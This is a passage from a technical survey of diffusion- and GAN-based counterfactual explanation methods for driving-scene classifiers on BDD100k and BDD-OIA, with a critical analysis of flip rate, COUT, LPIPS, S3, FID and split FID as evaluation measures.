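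The image with the nearer car is still ambiguous because two things changed at once. Separate searches over position and style could help resolve this, and Zemni and colleagues ran a style-only version of OCTET on other scenes. For "Forward" and "Stop", the full search changed the distance to the car in front, while the style-only search changed the brake lights. Both searches used the same photographs and decision model. Both explanations can be true, and they differ because of what each search was free to change.

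This freedom can worsen a method's reported scores. Zemni and colleagues note that the perceptual distance they used to measure closeness gives disproportionate weight to structural changes. An image with a displaced car may therefore score worse than one with brighter lamps, even if the decision model relied on the distance to the car.

### Steering a diffusion model with gradients

One way to edit a photograph with a diffusion model is to add moderate noise, which erases fine detail but preserves the broad layout. The method then removes the noise in small steps, steering each one towards the target decision. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced this approach to the field with DiME.

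They had to deal with the fact that the decision model had learned from clean images only, so its output on a noisy one is unreliable. At each step, DiME therefore runs the diffusion model all the way to a clean image $x_t$, gives that image to the decision model and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the noisy image $z_t$ and uses the gradient to choose the next one:

$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\, g_t,\; \Sigma(z_t)\right), \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\, \nabla_{x_t} L(x_t)$$

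The diffusion model predicts the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\Sigma$ of a slightly cleaner image, and $g_t$ shifts that mean. The loss $L$ combines the decision loss with a penalty for differing from the query image, and $\alpha_t$ is the share of the original signal left at step $t$. The factor $1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ is an approximation, because an exact gradient would have to pass back through every denoising step, which takes too much memory. If the finished image does not produce the target decision, DiME starts again with a larger weight on the decision loss, and stops after three attempts.

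Because of the inner runs, DiME needs about 1,800 denoising steps per image from a starting point of 60 steps, according to Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. DiME also has no mask, so the whole image passes through the noise, and trees, façades and tarmac can all change slightly.

Jeanneret and colleagues designed DiME for small face portraits and tested it only on those. Its driving results come from their later paper on its successor, ACE, for which they had to adapt DiME to driving scenes. They found that starting from 45 steps instead of 60 gave better driving images, but they could not raise the flip rate above 90.5%.

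ACE works in two stages. It begins with an ordinary adversarial attack, but places a diffusion model between the altered image and the decision model. With $F_\tau$ for a filter that adds $\tau$ steps of noise and removes them again, the attack solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\; L_{\text{decision}}(M(F_\tau(x')),\, y) + \lambda_d\, d(x', x^q)$$

The decision model receives only the filtered image. Since the filter removes most fine noise, the attack relies mainly on changes large or smooth enough to survive it. For driving scenes, Jeanneret and colleagues used 5 of 100 noise steps and allowed the attack 50 updates to the image. They tried two distances $d$, so results tables have two rows for ACE. The absolute distance (ℓ1) gave sparser changes, while the Euclidean distance (ℓ2) gave broader ones.

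In the second stage, ACE compares the attacked image with the query image and makes a mask of the areas that differ most, widened slightly. It then adds noise to the attacked image and denoises it again. At every step, it replaces everything outside the mask with the query image at the same noise level, so the result is identical to the query image outside the mask.

This copying gives ACE a large advantage on scores that compare its images with photographs. Jeanneret and colleagues measured the effect on face portraits in their paper on TIME. Removing the second stage worsened ACE's score on the usual measure of realism from 3.21 to 26.1 for smiles (lower is better). STEEX and OCTET repaint every pixel, so their scores include the errors of the whole reconstruction.

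ACE explores a narrow range of changes. In the TIME paper, Jeanneret and colleagues remark that on driving scenes it mainly makes small modifications, such as changing the red lights, which they call "not inaccurate" but too constrained to reveal much else. A person may also overlook its changes. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) found that on face images, both DiME and ACE switched the output through faint, low-contrast changes. Street images may differ, but a faint change to a ten-pixel traffic light would be even harder to see.

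### Choosing the pixels at every step

ACE sets its mask once, after the attack, while MaskDiME, by Guo and colleagues, chooses a new mask at every denoising step. MaskDiME steers the same way as DiME but replaces the computationally heavy inner runs with a single calculation that estimates the clean image. FastDiME, the method of *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), had already made this change.

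Guo and colleagues found that, on portraits of smiling and non-smiling people, the shortcut alone switched the output in only 55.2% of cases. Multiplying the gradients by eight brought this to 100%, but left visible artefacts. They then added the masks to keep the stronger gradients from spoiling the rest of the picture.

At each step, MaskDiME computes how strongly the decision loss responds to each pixel of the estimated clean image. On driving scenes, the mask $m_t$ covers the 10% of pixels with the largest response, plus a small margin. The next image is a combination of two:

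$$z_{t-1} = m_t \odot \hat z_{t-1} + (1 - m_t) \odot \tilde z_{t-1}$$

MaskDiME uses the steered image $\hat z_{t-1}$ inside the mask and $\tilde z_{t-1}$, the query image with the matching amount of noise, everywhere else. A second mask, covering half as many pixels, controls which parts of the clean estimate may differ from the query. Guo and colleagues added it because the decision model's gradients shrink as the image approaches the target decision. With a single mask, the terms that pull the image back towards the query then outweighed those gradients.

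At the last step no noise remains, so the formula restores the original photograph outside the final mask. MaskDiME therefore shares ACE's advantage on closeness and realism. But its mask is large, covering ten per cent of the image. At 512 by 256, that is about 13,100 pixels before the margin is added, while a traffic light ten pixels tall covers fewer than 100. The mask has the same nominal size in every scene because it depends on the ranking of the gradients, not their magnitude. If only the traffic light matters, the search may still alter more than a hundred times its area, and only the penalties for departing from the query discourage this.

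Guo and colleagues show driving examples in which MaskDiME changes the colour of traffic lights more clearly than ACE does. They acknowledge that noisy gradients can put the mask in the wrong place, which they expect mainly when a classifier has many classes. MaskDiME has no mechanism for moving a car as a unit, so to bring one closer it would have to repaint the car and its surroundings within the pixels it is allowed to change.

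*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) tests another adversarial approach on BDD-OIA, again at 512 by 256 pixels. For image classifiers in general, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, train a network to move an image directly towards a chosen class in pixel space. They report that this takes much less computation than diffusion methods.

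### Editing without gradients

TIME is the black-box method among the six. It uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model already trained on a very large general collection. Jeanneret and colleagues leave the model unchanged and learn only a few new "words" for it, which takes hours instead of the days needed to train a generator. They learn one word for each output of the decision model, and another for the general look of the dataset, using all the training images.

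To explain a photograph, TIME describes it with the word for its current output and works backwards to a partly noisy version from which the model could recover the photograph almost exactly. It then removes the noise again with the word for the target decision. At each step, the predicted noise is

$$\epsilon = (1 + w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, C_{\text{target}}) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, C_{\text{source}})$$

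where $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, C)$ is the noise that the model predicts for the image $z_t$ and the phrase $C$. The formula pulls the image towards the target word and pushes it away from the original one, and a larger $w$ strengthens both effects. If the output does not switch, TIME tries again with more noise or a larger $w$.

Adding more noise makes the method succeed more often, but the altered image is less similar to the original. On portraits, with $w$ at 4, Jeanneret and colleagues raised the number of noise steps from 25 to 35. The share of successful images rose from 41.0% to 92.9%, while the average similarity between the altered face and the original fell from 0.857 to 0.673. A method that retries with more noise therefore makes its largest changes to the images that are hardest to switch.

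TIME uses the decision model only to sort the training images and check the finished result. It has no gradient to indicate which parts of a given photograph affected the decision. The word for "Stop" can therefore come to represent anything common in the images that the decision model labels "Stop", including features that have no effect on its output. In one driving example, TIME removed the red lights and added motion blur, and the output changed from "Stop" to "Forward". Moving cars produce blurred images, so the decision model may use blur as a cue. Alternatively, TIME may have added blur only because it is common in the "Forward" images, and removing the red lights alone may have changed the output.

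TIME altered much of each BDD100k scene, perhaps partly because streets lack the regularity of face images, in which the layout varies little and a single word can capture a smile. Jeanneret and colleagues concluded that complex scenes need purpose-built methods, and cited OCTET's object-based generator as an example.

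## How validity is counted

The check on the decision model's output gives a yes or no for each altered image, and papers report the share that pass. Suppose a method alters $N$ query images. With $x'_i$ for the altered version of image $i$ and $y_i$ for its target decision, the flip rate is

$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[M(x'_i) = y_i\big]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the decision model $M$ gives the target decision and 0 otherwise. Zemni and colleagues call this the success rate. Jeanneret and colleagues use "flip rate" and sometimes "success ratio", *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* has "Flip Ratio", and other papers simply write "validity".

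### What the formula leaves open

The flip rate depends on the threshold at which a classifier's probability is treated as a decision. The threshold is usually 0.5, though papers rarely state it. If five altered images have target probabilities of 0.51, 0.55, 0.62, 0.90 and 0.97, the flip rate is 100% at a threshold of 0.5 and 40% at 0.7. Every flip also counts equally, even though a query image that starts at 0.49 needs far less change than one that starts at 0.02.

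Classifiers with several outputs raise another problem, because each explanation targets only one of them. The four-action classifier gives a yes-or-no answer for each of forward, stop, left and right, in that order. Suppose its answers for a query image are [1, 0, 1, 0] and the target is a "yes" for stop. An altered image with the answers [0, 1, 0, 0] counts as a success, even though the answers for forward and left have also changed. The alteration may have made the whole road look blocked. A stricter count would require the untargeted answers to stay the same, but it would also reject some sensible explanations, since a new red light should affect both stop and forward.

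The formula also doesn't account for how many attempts a method had. DiME and MaskDiME can each try three weights on the decision loss. If each attempt had an independent 55% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed on 91% of images. Attempts on the same image are not independent, so the gain is probably smaller, but the flip rate still partly depends on the number of retries.

The flip rate also depends on the method's settings. When Jeanneret and colleagues ran DiME with its default settings on high-resolution face portraits, it changed the classifier's decision for only 41% of them. Increasing the weight of the loss raised this to 97%. Zemni and colleagues varied the weight on the distance term for OCTET and STEEX, and for the right-turn label their plotted success rates run from 44.1% to 100%. A single flip rate is therefore one point on a curve, and a method can usually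 reach a higher rate by making larger changes.

Finally, a paper may drop the failed images before computing the other scores. Jeanneret and colleagues describe FID, the usual measure of realism, as a comparison between the original images and only the valid counterfactuals. The FastDiME paper does the same. Dropping failed images is reasonable because an image that fails to switch the output is not a counterfactual explanation, but doing so can favour a method that fails on difficult scenes.

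Suppose 800 of 1,000 images are easy to switch and 200 are hard. Method A switches only the easy ones, with an average change of 0.10 on some distance scale. Method B makes identical changes to the easy images and also switches the hard ones, which take an average change of 0.40. Over successful images, A's average is 0.10 and B's is 0.16. B looks worse on closeness even though it does at least as well as A on every image. A fair comparison would use only the images that both methods switched, or at least report the flip rate beside every other score.

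### Flip rates near 100 per cent

On driving images there are now few failures left to drop. These are the published flip rates for the two-answer classifier, as Guo and colleagues collected them:

| Method | BDD100k | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|
| STEEX | 99.5% | not reported |
| DiME | 90.5% | 91.7% |
| ACE, ℓ1 distance | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| ACE, ℓ2 distance | 99.9% | 100% |
| TIME | 81.8% | not reported |
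| MaskDiME | 100% | 100% |

The five rows for methods that use gradients show flip rates between 90% and 100%, and four of them are at 99.5% or above. On a set of 1,000 images, the gap between ACE and MaskDiME on BDD100k would be a single image. The flip rate still separates TIME, which has no access to gradients, and DiME, which Jeanneret and colleagues had to adapt from small portraits, from the other methods, but it barely distinguishes those others from each other.

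Part of the reason may be that this classifier's prediction is easy to change. In their supplementary examples, Jeanneret and colleagues observe that ACE adds traffic-light colours to buildings to change the prediction. Jacob and colleagues had already found the same weakness in the same trained network using STEEX. ACE works quite differently from STEEX, so the effect is less likely to be peculiar to one generator. A search can therefore succeed by colouring a building, without finding the traffic light or moving a car.

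Flip rates are more informative on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals. For the sorrel horse and zebra classes, ACE reached 47.0% with the ℓ1 distance and 81.0% with ℓ2, while MaskDiME reached 99.7%. DiME flipped no images, according to results that Guo and colleagues took from another paper. The ceiling effect on driving images is therefore at least partly due to the driving task having only two answers.

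Some published flip rates are also less exact than they look. Guo and colleagues list 95.0% for both versions of ACE on high-resolution portraits, for both smiles and age. Four identical results are unlikely, so the figure probably comes from a remark by Jeanneret and colleagues that all their versions succeed at least 95% of the time.

### Decisions that change during reconstruction

The model's decision can also change during reconstruction, before the search begins. Zemni and colleagues measured how often this happens in OCTET, so one can estimate how many flips might not be caused by the search.

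With OCTET's full procedure, 91.3% of reconstructions received the same decision as the original photograph. Without the term that preserves the decision model's features, the share fell to 73.0%. With the encoder alone, before any refinement, it was 71.5%.

Take 1,000 query images and a single yes/no label. If 91.3% of the decisions survive, 87 have already switched when the search begins. With only two possible answers, a switched decision *is* the target decision. A program that compares the final image with the target would count all 87 as successes, unless the search happened to switch them back. This is unlikely, because the decision loss is already low at the starting point and the distance term discourages any movement away from it. Without the protective term, the number would be 270. (The classifier has four labels, and the paper does not specify whether a preserved decision means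 one label or all four. If all four had to match, fewer than 87 images might have switched on any particular label.)

Counting images that switched during reconstruction as successes has little effect on the flip rate. Suppose a method reports 990 successes out of 1,000, and 87 of them had switched during reconstruction. The search succeeded on 903 of the other 913 images, or 98.9%, compared with the reported 99.0%. The explanations are affected more, because about one in eleven of the successful images would differ from the photograph mainly by reconstruction errors, and anyone studying the differences would be trying to interpret the generator's mistakes. Without the protective term, the share would be more than one in four.

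Zemni and colleagues want every reconstruction to keep the original decision, but they define the success rate over all counterfactual examples. They describe no step that excludes images whose reconstruction already changed the decision, and they do not say whether the released code skips these images.

Scores for visual quality would not reveal the problem, because a detail such as a missing brake light covers few pixels. When Zemni and colleagues removed the protective term, the average perceptual distance between photograph and reconstruction improved slightly, from 42.3 to 41.5 on their scale, but the reconstructions failed to preserve nearly a fifth of all decisions. They noticed that STEEX's reconstructions sometimes lose brake lights and lane markings, which a driving classifier might depend on, but they report decision preservation only for OCTET.

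Diffusion methods need a similar precaution, since adding and removing noise can also switch an output. Jeanneret and colleagues chose ACE's noise level so that a filtered image looked like the original and received the same class. They did this by hand and give no rate. A simple control would be to run each method with the decision loss turned off and report how many outputs switch anyway. With $r_i$ for the image produced in this way, the flip rate could then be restricted to the cases where the search had something to do:

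$$\text{FR}^{*} = \frac{\#\{i : M(x'_i) = y_i \;\text{and}\; M(r_i) = M(x^q_i)\}}{\#\{i : M(r_i) = M(x^q_i)\}}$$

In the example above, this is the 903 out of 913.

### COUT

Two altered images can both produce the target decision even if one required changing only a few pixels and the other thousands. Khorram and Li (2022) introduced the Counterfactual Transition (COUT) score in *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations* to distinguish such cases.

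The calculation starts from the query image. A program ranks all pixels by how much they differ between the query and the altered image. It then copies the altered pixels into the query in $T$ batches, beginning with the most changed, and records the decision model's probabilities after each batch. The sequence starts at the query image $x^{(0)}$ and ends at the complete altered image $x^{(T)}$. For a class $k$, the average probability along the way is

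$$A_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{M_k(x^{(t)}) + M_k(x^{(t+1)})}{2}$$

and COUT is the difference between the target class $y$ and the original class $y_0$:

$$\text{COUT} = A_{y} - A_{y_0}$$

The score lies between −1 and 1. It is high if the model switches to the target early and confidently.

Suppose there are four batches and two altered images, both of which raise the probability of "Forward" from 0.1 to 0.9 and so count as flips. The first image gives values of 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The average is 0.775 for "Forward" and 0.225 for "Stop", so COUT is 0.55. This score is high because the most visible changes are also the ones that matter to the model. The second image gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Its averages are 0.375 and 0.625, so COUT is −0.25, because the model responds only after most of the altered pixels are in place.

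For a yes/no decision the two probabilities add up to 1, so COUT equals $2A_y - 1$. DiME's published COUT on BDD100k is 0.24, which means the target probability averages 0.62 over the transition from the original image to the counterfactual. ACE with the ℓ2 distance has a COUT of 0.79, for an average of 0.89, and MaskDiME has 0.85, for an average of about 0.93. COUT therefore still shows differences between methods when flip rates are close to 100%.

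COUT's intermediate images combine parts of two pictures and are unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output on them may be erratic. COUT also ranks pixels by how much they change. If a generator redraws the entire scene, reconstruction errors along the edges of buildings may rank above a small traffic light and delay the switch in the model's prediction, so a low COUT can come from poor reconstruction.

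A high COUT does not guarantee a good picture either. On portraits, the unmasked version of MaskDiME with stronger gradients left visible artefacts but scored 0.96, higher than the full method's 0.87, because the decision model's output changed almost as soon as the first pixels were inserted. COUT rewards changes that strongly affect the decision model, whether or not they mean anything to a person.

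### Just across the boundary, or far past it

By the definition of a counterfactual explanation, a search should stop as soon as the decision changes, since any further change is more than the minimum. The cost of going on is easy to see in a simple model whose output is a logistic function of a weighted sum. The distance needed to move from probability $p_0$ to $p$ is proportional to

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

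In a linear classifier with a logistic output, raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.5 takes a log-odds increase of 2.2. Reaching 0.9 takes 4.4, and reaching 0.99 takes 6.8. A flip to 0.9 therefore takes twice as much change as one that just reaches 0.5. A deep network is not linear, but it has the same kind of trade-off between the confidence of a flip and the size of the change.

The FastDiME paper, by contrast, aims for an image that clearly belongs to the target class, so it maximises the target probability instead of stopping at the decision boundary. It compares FastDiME with ACE on portraits and adds two measures of confidence. The first is the mean absolute difference between the model's confidence in the original image and in the altered one. For smiles, this was 0.82 for FastDiME, 0.72 for ACE with the ℓ1 distance and 0.59 for ACE with ℓ2. The second measures how far the output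 is from complete certainty in the target, and FastDiME also did better on it. In the paper's examples, FastDiME's smiles are more obvious, and one of ACE's images looks natural but has no noticeable change of expression.

ACE nevertheless had the better COUT on smiles, 0.78 with ℓ1 against 0.45 for FastDiME. The paper attributes this to ACE needing only to cross the decision boundary, but that is hard to reconcile with the formula, in which a higher final probability raises the score. ACE probably scores better because it concentrates its changes in a few pixels, so the prediction switches early. MaskDiME's COUT of 0.87 on the same task corresponds to an average target probability above 0.93, so a method can switch the prediction early and still reach a high final probability.

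One practical argument for moving past the boundary is that a flip that only just succeeds may not last. The FastDiME paper points out that the classifier doesn't guide ACE's last step, which restores the original picture outside the mask, so this step could undo the flip. In Jeanneret and colleagues' own tests, this hardly happened. For age, with the ℓ2 distance, the flip rate was 99.6% before the last step and 99.4% after it. But the FastDiME paper reports 77.5% for the same version of ACE, using the same classifier and diffusion model.

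Neither paper explains the gap of 22 percentage points. Images close to the boundary might switch back after a small disturbance, such as the rounding of pixel values when a file is saved. Different settings or test images could also be responsible. The same method on the same task can look nearly perfect or fail on more than a fifth of the images, and Guo and colleagues reprint the lower figure.

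An image just past the boundary shows an engineer how small a change would have flipped the decision, for example a traffic light that is slightly less red. If the image is far past the boundary, it shows an example the model classifies with high confidence, and a person is more likely to spot the difference. Both count equally toward the flip rate, so papers should report the target probability next to it.

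Confidence does not rule out adversarial examples, however. An attack can drive the target probability close to 1 with changes that nobody can see, and the resulting image is fully valid because $M(x') = y$. To rule out implausible images, Sevellec and colleagues add a condition to the usual search for the closest image that the model assigns to the target class:

$$q_{y}(x') \geq \varepsilon$$

Here $q_y$ is the probability density of real images of the target class, and $\varepsilon$ is the minimum density that the altered image must reach. The flip rate tests only the class condition. Even ACE's raw images from the attack stage, which have visible artefacts, switched the output 99.8% of the time on smiles. Nobody can test the plausibility condition directly because the true density is unknown, so Sevellec and colleagues approximate it with a generator trained on real images. In practice,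 benchmarks measure plausibility with separate realism scores, which rate a whole set of images rather than passing or failing each one.

### Outputs that are not classes

A flip is only defined if the model chooses among a few answers. Many networks in a driving system produce something else, such as a map of the road or a planned path. For planned paths, newer benchmarks measure how far the path moves. Zemni and colleagues extended OCTET to explain one of these networks, a DeepLabv3 segmentation model trained to label each pixel of a BDD100k image as the car's own lane, a neighbouring lane the car could use, or background.

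The target decision no longer follows from the original one, because a segmentation map has no single opposite, so a person has to draw the target. Zemni and colleagues took the network's output for a photograph and edited it by hand, adding a lane, removing one, or extending a region slightly. They then ran the same search as before, with a segmentation loss instead of the classification loss, to find a scene for which the network would produce the edited map.

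The resulting scenes had different road markings and vehicle positions. Zemni and colleagues conclude that the network treats a lane behind a broken white line as drivable, but not one behind a double yellow line, especially if the lane is also hatched. When a car stands in a drivable lane, the network can mark only the unoccupied part as free. A driver could plausibly follow these rules, and a class label could not have expressed the last one.

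They show a few examples and give no validity score. A score modeled on the flip rate would be hard to define, because a 512 by 256 image has 131,072 pixels and the output will hardly ever match a hand-drawn map on all of them. A benchmark could instead report two numbers. If the person edited 6,000 pixels and the network's new output agrees with the edit on 5,400 of them, the search achieved 90% of the requested change. If 2,500 of the other 125,072 pixels also changed class, the side effect was 2%. The benchmark would still need a threshold for each number to decide which explanations are valid. A low score could also mean that the person drew a map no real road would produce, such as one with a lane that ends in mid-air, so that the search failed for a reason unrelated to the method.

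## How closeness and realism are measured

A method can reach a flip rate near 100% whether it recolours one traffic light or changes the whole street, so driving papers also report scores for how close an altered image is to its query image and how much the altered images look like real photographs. These scores use features from pretrained networks and do not involve the decision model.

### Distances between two images

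The simplest distance between two images adds up the differences between corresponding pixels. But shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel changes nearly every value, although a person sees the same picture. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports several versions of this distance for photographs of animals.

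LPIPS, the perceptual distance that Zemni and colleagues use, compares features instead of raw pixels. Both images pass through an image-recognition network, and a program compares the features at each position in several of its layers:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x, x^q) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\lVert w_l \odot \big(f^{\,l}_{hw}(x) - f^{\,l}_{hw}(x^q)\big) \big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $f^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the normalised list of features at row $h$ and column $w$ of layer $l$, which has height $H_l$ and width $W_l$. The weights $w_l$ come from human judgements of which images look alike. Identical images score 0, and a higher score means a larger difference.

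LPIPS compares features at the same position, so a moved object counts twice, once where it was and once where it is now. If a car covering 60 by 40 pixels moves sideways by its own width, about 4,800 pixels change. Switching off two brake lights of 6 by 4 pixels each changes 48, which is 100 times fewer, although the decision model may respond to either change. This is probably why LPIPS penalises moved objects heavily, as Zemni and colleagues noticed, and why a method like STEEX, which can only recolour, tends to look closer to the query image than one that can also move cars.

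For the ACE experiments, Jeanneret and colleagues introduced a different measure, SimSiam Similarity or S3. SimSiam is a network that learned from unlabelled photographs. With $S(x)$ for its features of image $x$, the score is the cosine of the angle between two feature lists:

$$S^3(x, x^q) = \frac{S(x)\cdot S(x^q)}{\lVert S(x)\rVert\,\lVert S(x^q)\rVert}$$

An S3 score of 1 means that the two feature vectors point in the same direction. S3 rises with closeness while LPIPS falls, and the two use different networks, so scores on one can't be converted into scores on the other. For this reason alone, the closeness results for OCTET and ACE are not comparable.

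In practice, S3 scores fall in a narrow range. On high-resolution portraits, pairs of random faces scored 0.43, while DiME scored 0.94 and ACE 0.99 for a smile classifier. On BDD100k, DiME scored 0.946 and the two versions of ACE scored 0.995 and 0.997. Guo and colleagues round both ACE values to 1.0 in their table, which a reader could take to mean that nothing changed. Jeanneret and colleagues give no score for random pairs of street scenes, so it is unclear how much of DiME's 0.946 is due to any two streets looking somewhat alike.

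S3 also calls for caution because SimSiam is trained to give similar features to two distorted copies of one photograph, and the standard distortions include cropping and colour shifts. S3 may therefore be least sensitive to changes in colour, such as a traffic light turning from red to green.

### What portraits allow and streets do not

Researchers who explain face classifiers can also check whether the altered portrait still shows the same person. Face Verification Accuracy is the share of altered portraits whose features from a face-recognition network have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with those of the original. Good methods score so close to 100% that this measure does little to separate them. On small portraits with smiles as the target, DiME scored 98.3% and ACE 99.9%. Jeanneret and colleagues proposed averaging the similarities instead of applying a threshold, and they call the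 result Face Similarity. This measure showed a clearer gap, with DiME scoring 0.729 and ACE with the ℓ1 distance scoring 0.874.

A further measure counts what changed. The portrait collections carry labels for 40 attributes, such as age and smiling, and researchers train a separate network, the oracle, to recognise them. The Mean Number of Attributes Changed is

$$\text{MNAC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a}\mathbf{1}\big[O_a(x'_i) \neq O_a(x^q_i)\big]$$

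where $O_a$ is the oracle's yes or no for attribute $a$. For smiles on high-resolution portraits, Jacob and colleagues report 5.27 changed attributes for STEEX and 7.41 for DiVE. The ideal is not always 1, because a real smile also lifts the cheeks and may open the mouth. Another measure, Correlation Difference, therefore checks whether attributes change together in the way they do in the training data.

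Driving scenes have no accepted equivalent of either check. Jeanneret and colleagues introduced S3 because face verification works only on faces, but S3 gives one number for the whole image and does not list what changed. A place-recognition network could confirm that two images show the same street, but to do this reliably it would have to ignore cars and the colour of lights, which are what an engineer wants to track.

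An oracle trained to predict the 21 reasons in BDD-OIA as attributes would probably make many errors, judging by the low joint F1 of Hosseini Azad and colleagues' network. The reasons also describe the scene as a whole. If a method repainted five of the dozen vehicles in a street, or moved the car ahead five metres closer, the answer to "is a car in the way?" might stay the same. A useful count of changes in street scenes would have to track individual objects, including their positions and lights, and none of the driving papers discussed here proposes one.

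Jeanneret and colleagues tested S3 as a substitute for Face Similarity by comparing the two on portraits. Both measures ranked random pairs, DiME, finished ACE images and unfinished ACE images in the same order for smiles and for age, though four items make this a light test. For age, Face Similarity clearly separated ACE from DiME, at 0.774 against 0.660, while their S3 scores were 0.942 and 0.938. A difference that is clear with Face Similarity's specialised network can therefore be very small with S3's general one, and only the general network is available for street scenes.

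### Fréchet Inception Distance

Realism scores compare whole sets of images. A program feeds both sets through Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers. For each set it computes the average of these numbers, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is

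$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_F - \mu_{CF} \rVert_2^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_F + \Sigma_{CF} - 2\,(\Sigma_F \Sigma_{CF})^{1/2}\Big)$$

where $F$ stands for the photographs and $CF$ for the altered images. The first term is the squared distance between the two averages. It grows if, for example, all the altered images are blurrier than the photographs. The second term compares the spread of the two sets, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of the matrix in brackets. This term grows if the altered images all look alike while the photographs vary.

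With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_F-\mu_{CF})^2 + (\sigma_F-\sigma_{CF})^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the photographs, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the altered images, FID is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

FID does not compare an altered image with its own query image. A method that answered each query with a photograph of another street from the same set, using each photograph once, would score a perfect 0. OCTET's reconstructions show a milder version of this problem. When Zemni and colleagues removed the perceptual term from the procedure that finds a photograph's blobs, FID improved from 53.3 to 50.2, but average LPIPS worsened from 0.423 to 0.562. The reconstructions resembled their originals less, even though as a set they looked more like street photographs.

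### The reconstruction floor

Jacob and colleagues measured FID between all their altered images and the query images, and obtained 58.8 for STEEX on BDD100k. They took this as a sign of realism because the older method PE scored 141.6. But the score reflects both the changes that switch the decision and the errors the generator makes whenever it redraws a street.

Zemni and colleagues measured the second kind separately. They reconstructed 1,000 BDD100k images without searching for a counterfactual, and compared the results with the originals:

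| Generator | FID of plain reconstructions | LPIPS of plain reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| STEEX | 60.2 | 0.435 |
| OCTET | 53.3 | 0.423 |

STEEX's reconstructions, made without trying to change the model's decision, score slightly worse than its altered images did in the earlier paper. Most of the altered images' 58.8 may therefore come from the generator. Subtracting one score from the other would not be valid, because the image sets differ and the later test gave STEEX hand-made masks instead of predicted ones. A proper measurement would score the reconstructions and altered versions of the same query images.

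Set size complicates the comparison further. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that FID contains an error proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of images. The error also depends on the generator. When they trained two networks of identical design, the one with the better FID at one value of $N$ had the worse FID at another. They conclude that no comparison at a fixed $N$ is reliable. In *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026), however, halving the number of images from 50,000 to 25,000 raised FID by only 0.66 on average and left the ranking unchanged. Driving tests use far fewer images. If Jacob and colleagues used all 10,000 images in BDD100k's validation set, the 60.2 from 1,000 images probably contains more of this error than the 58.8, and the true floor for STEEX is lower.

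Reconstruction error also sets a minimum for LPIPS. Zemni and colleagues report that the search for a counterfactual adds no LPIPS distance beyond what the reconstruction introduces. Jacob and colleagues found the same problem with DiVE on portraits. When the target was a smile, only 35.7% of its altered portraits passed as the same person, but its plain reconstructions passed only 45.9% of the time, so most of the identity loss occurred before the search began.

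### Copied pixels and split FID

ACE with the ℓ1 distance has an FID of 1.02 on BDD100k. It copies everything outside its mask from the query image, so most of each altered picture is identical to the photograph it is compared with. A method that returned the query images unchanged would score exactly 0. An attack with invisible noise would probably score close to 0, and would also do well on LPIPS and S3. The low FID alone therefore does not show whether ACE generates convincing traffic lights or just changes very little of the image.

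Jeanneret and colleagues raised this objection to their own result. They argue that the untouched pixels dominate FID, and they introduced split FID (sFID) to remove the bias. They randomly divide the dataset in two, alter the images in one part and compute FID against the untouched photographs in the other, so no altered image is compared with its own original. They repeat this ten times and report the mean. With sFID, ACE's score rises from 1.02 to 6.25, and DiME's from 7.94 to 11.40.

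Jeanneret and colleagues support the argument with an experiment on small portraits, comparing ACE's images straight after the adversarial attack with the same images after a pass through the full diffusion model. For age, the attacked images had the better FID (3.93 against 4.23), but the images from the diffusion model had the better sFID (6.20 against 6.71). On high-resolution portraits, ACE with the ℓ2 distance had a better FID than DiME for age (16.4 against 18.7) but a slightly worse sFID (28.2 against 27.8). Luu and colleagues point out that sFID varies with how the dataset is divided. Jeanneret and colleagues do not report how much their ten runs differed, so the 0.4 gap in sFID may be due to chance.

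The size of the dataset seems to affect sFID more than the method does. These are the scores for ACE with the ℓ1 distance, next to the size of each validation set:

| Dataset | Images in validation set | FID | sFID | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA portraits, smile | 19,868 | 1.27 | 3.97 | 2.70 |
| BDD100k | 10,000 | 1.02 | 6.25 | 5.23 |
| BDD-OIA | 2,270 | 2.09 | 22.13 | 20.04 |
| CelebA-HQ portraits, smile | 2,000 | 3.21 | 20.2 | 16.99 |

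The two scores differ much more on small image sets than on large ones, for both faces and streets. The error that Chong and Forsyth describe would produce this pattern, assuming the runs covered whole validation sets. Two random halves of a small collection differ by chance, and sFID includes that difference even when the images are unaltered. Much of the 22.13 on BDD-OIA may be the distance between two groups of about 1,100 street photographs each. An easy control is to compute FID between two unaltered halves and report it beside the sFID, but the ACE paper gives no such figure.

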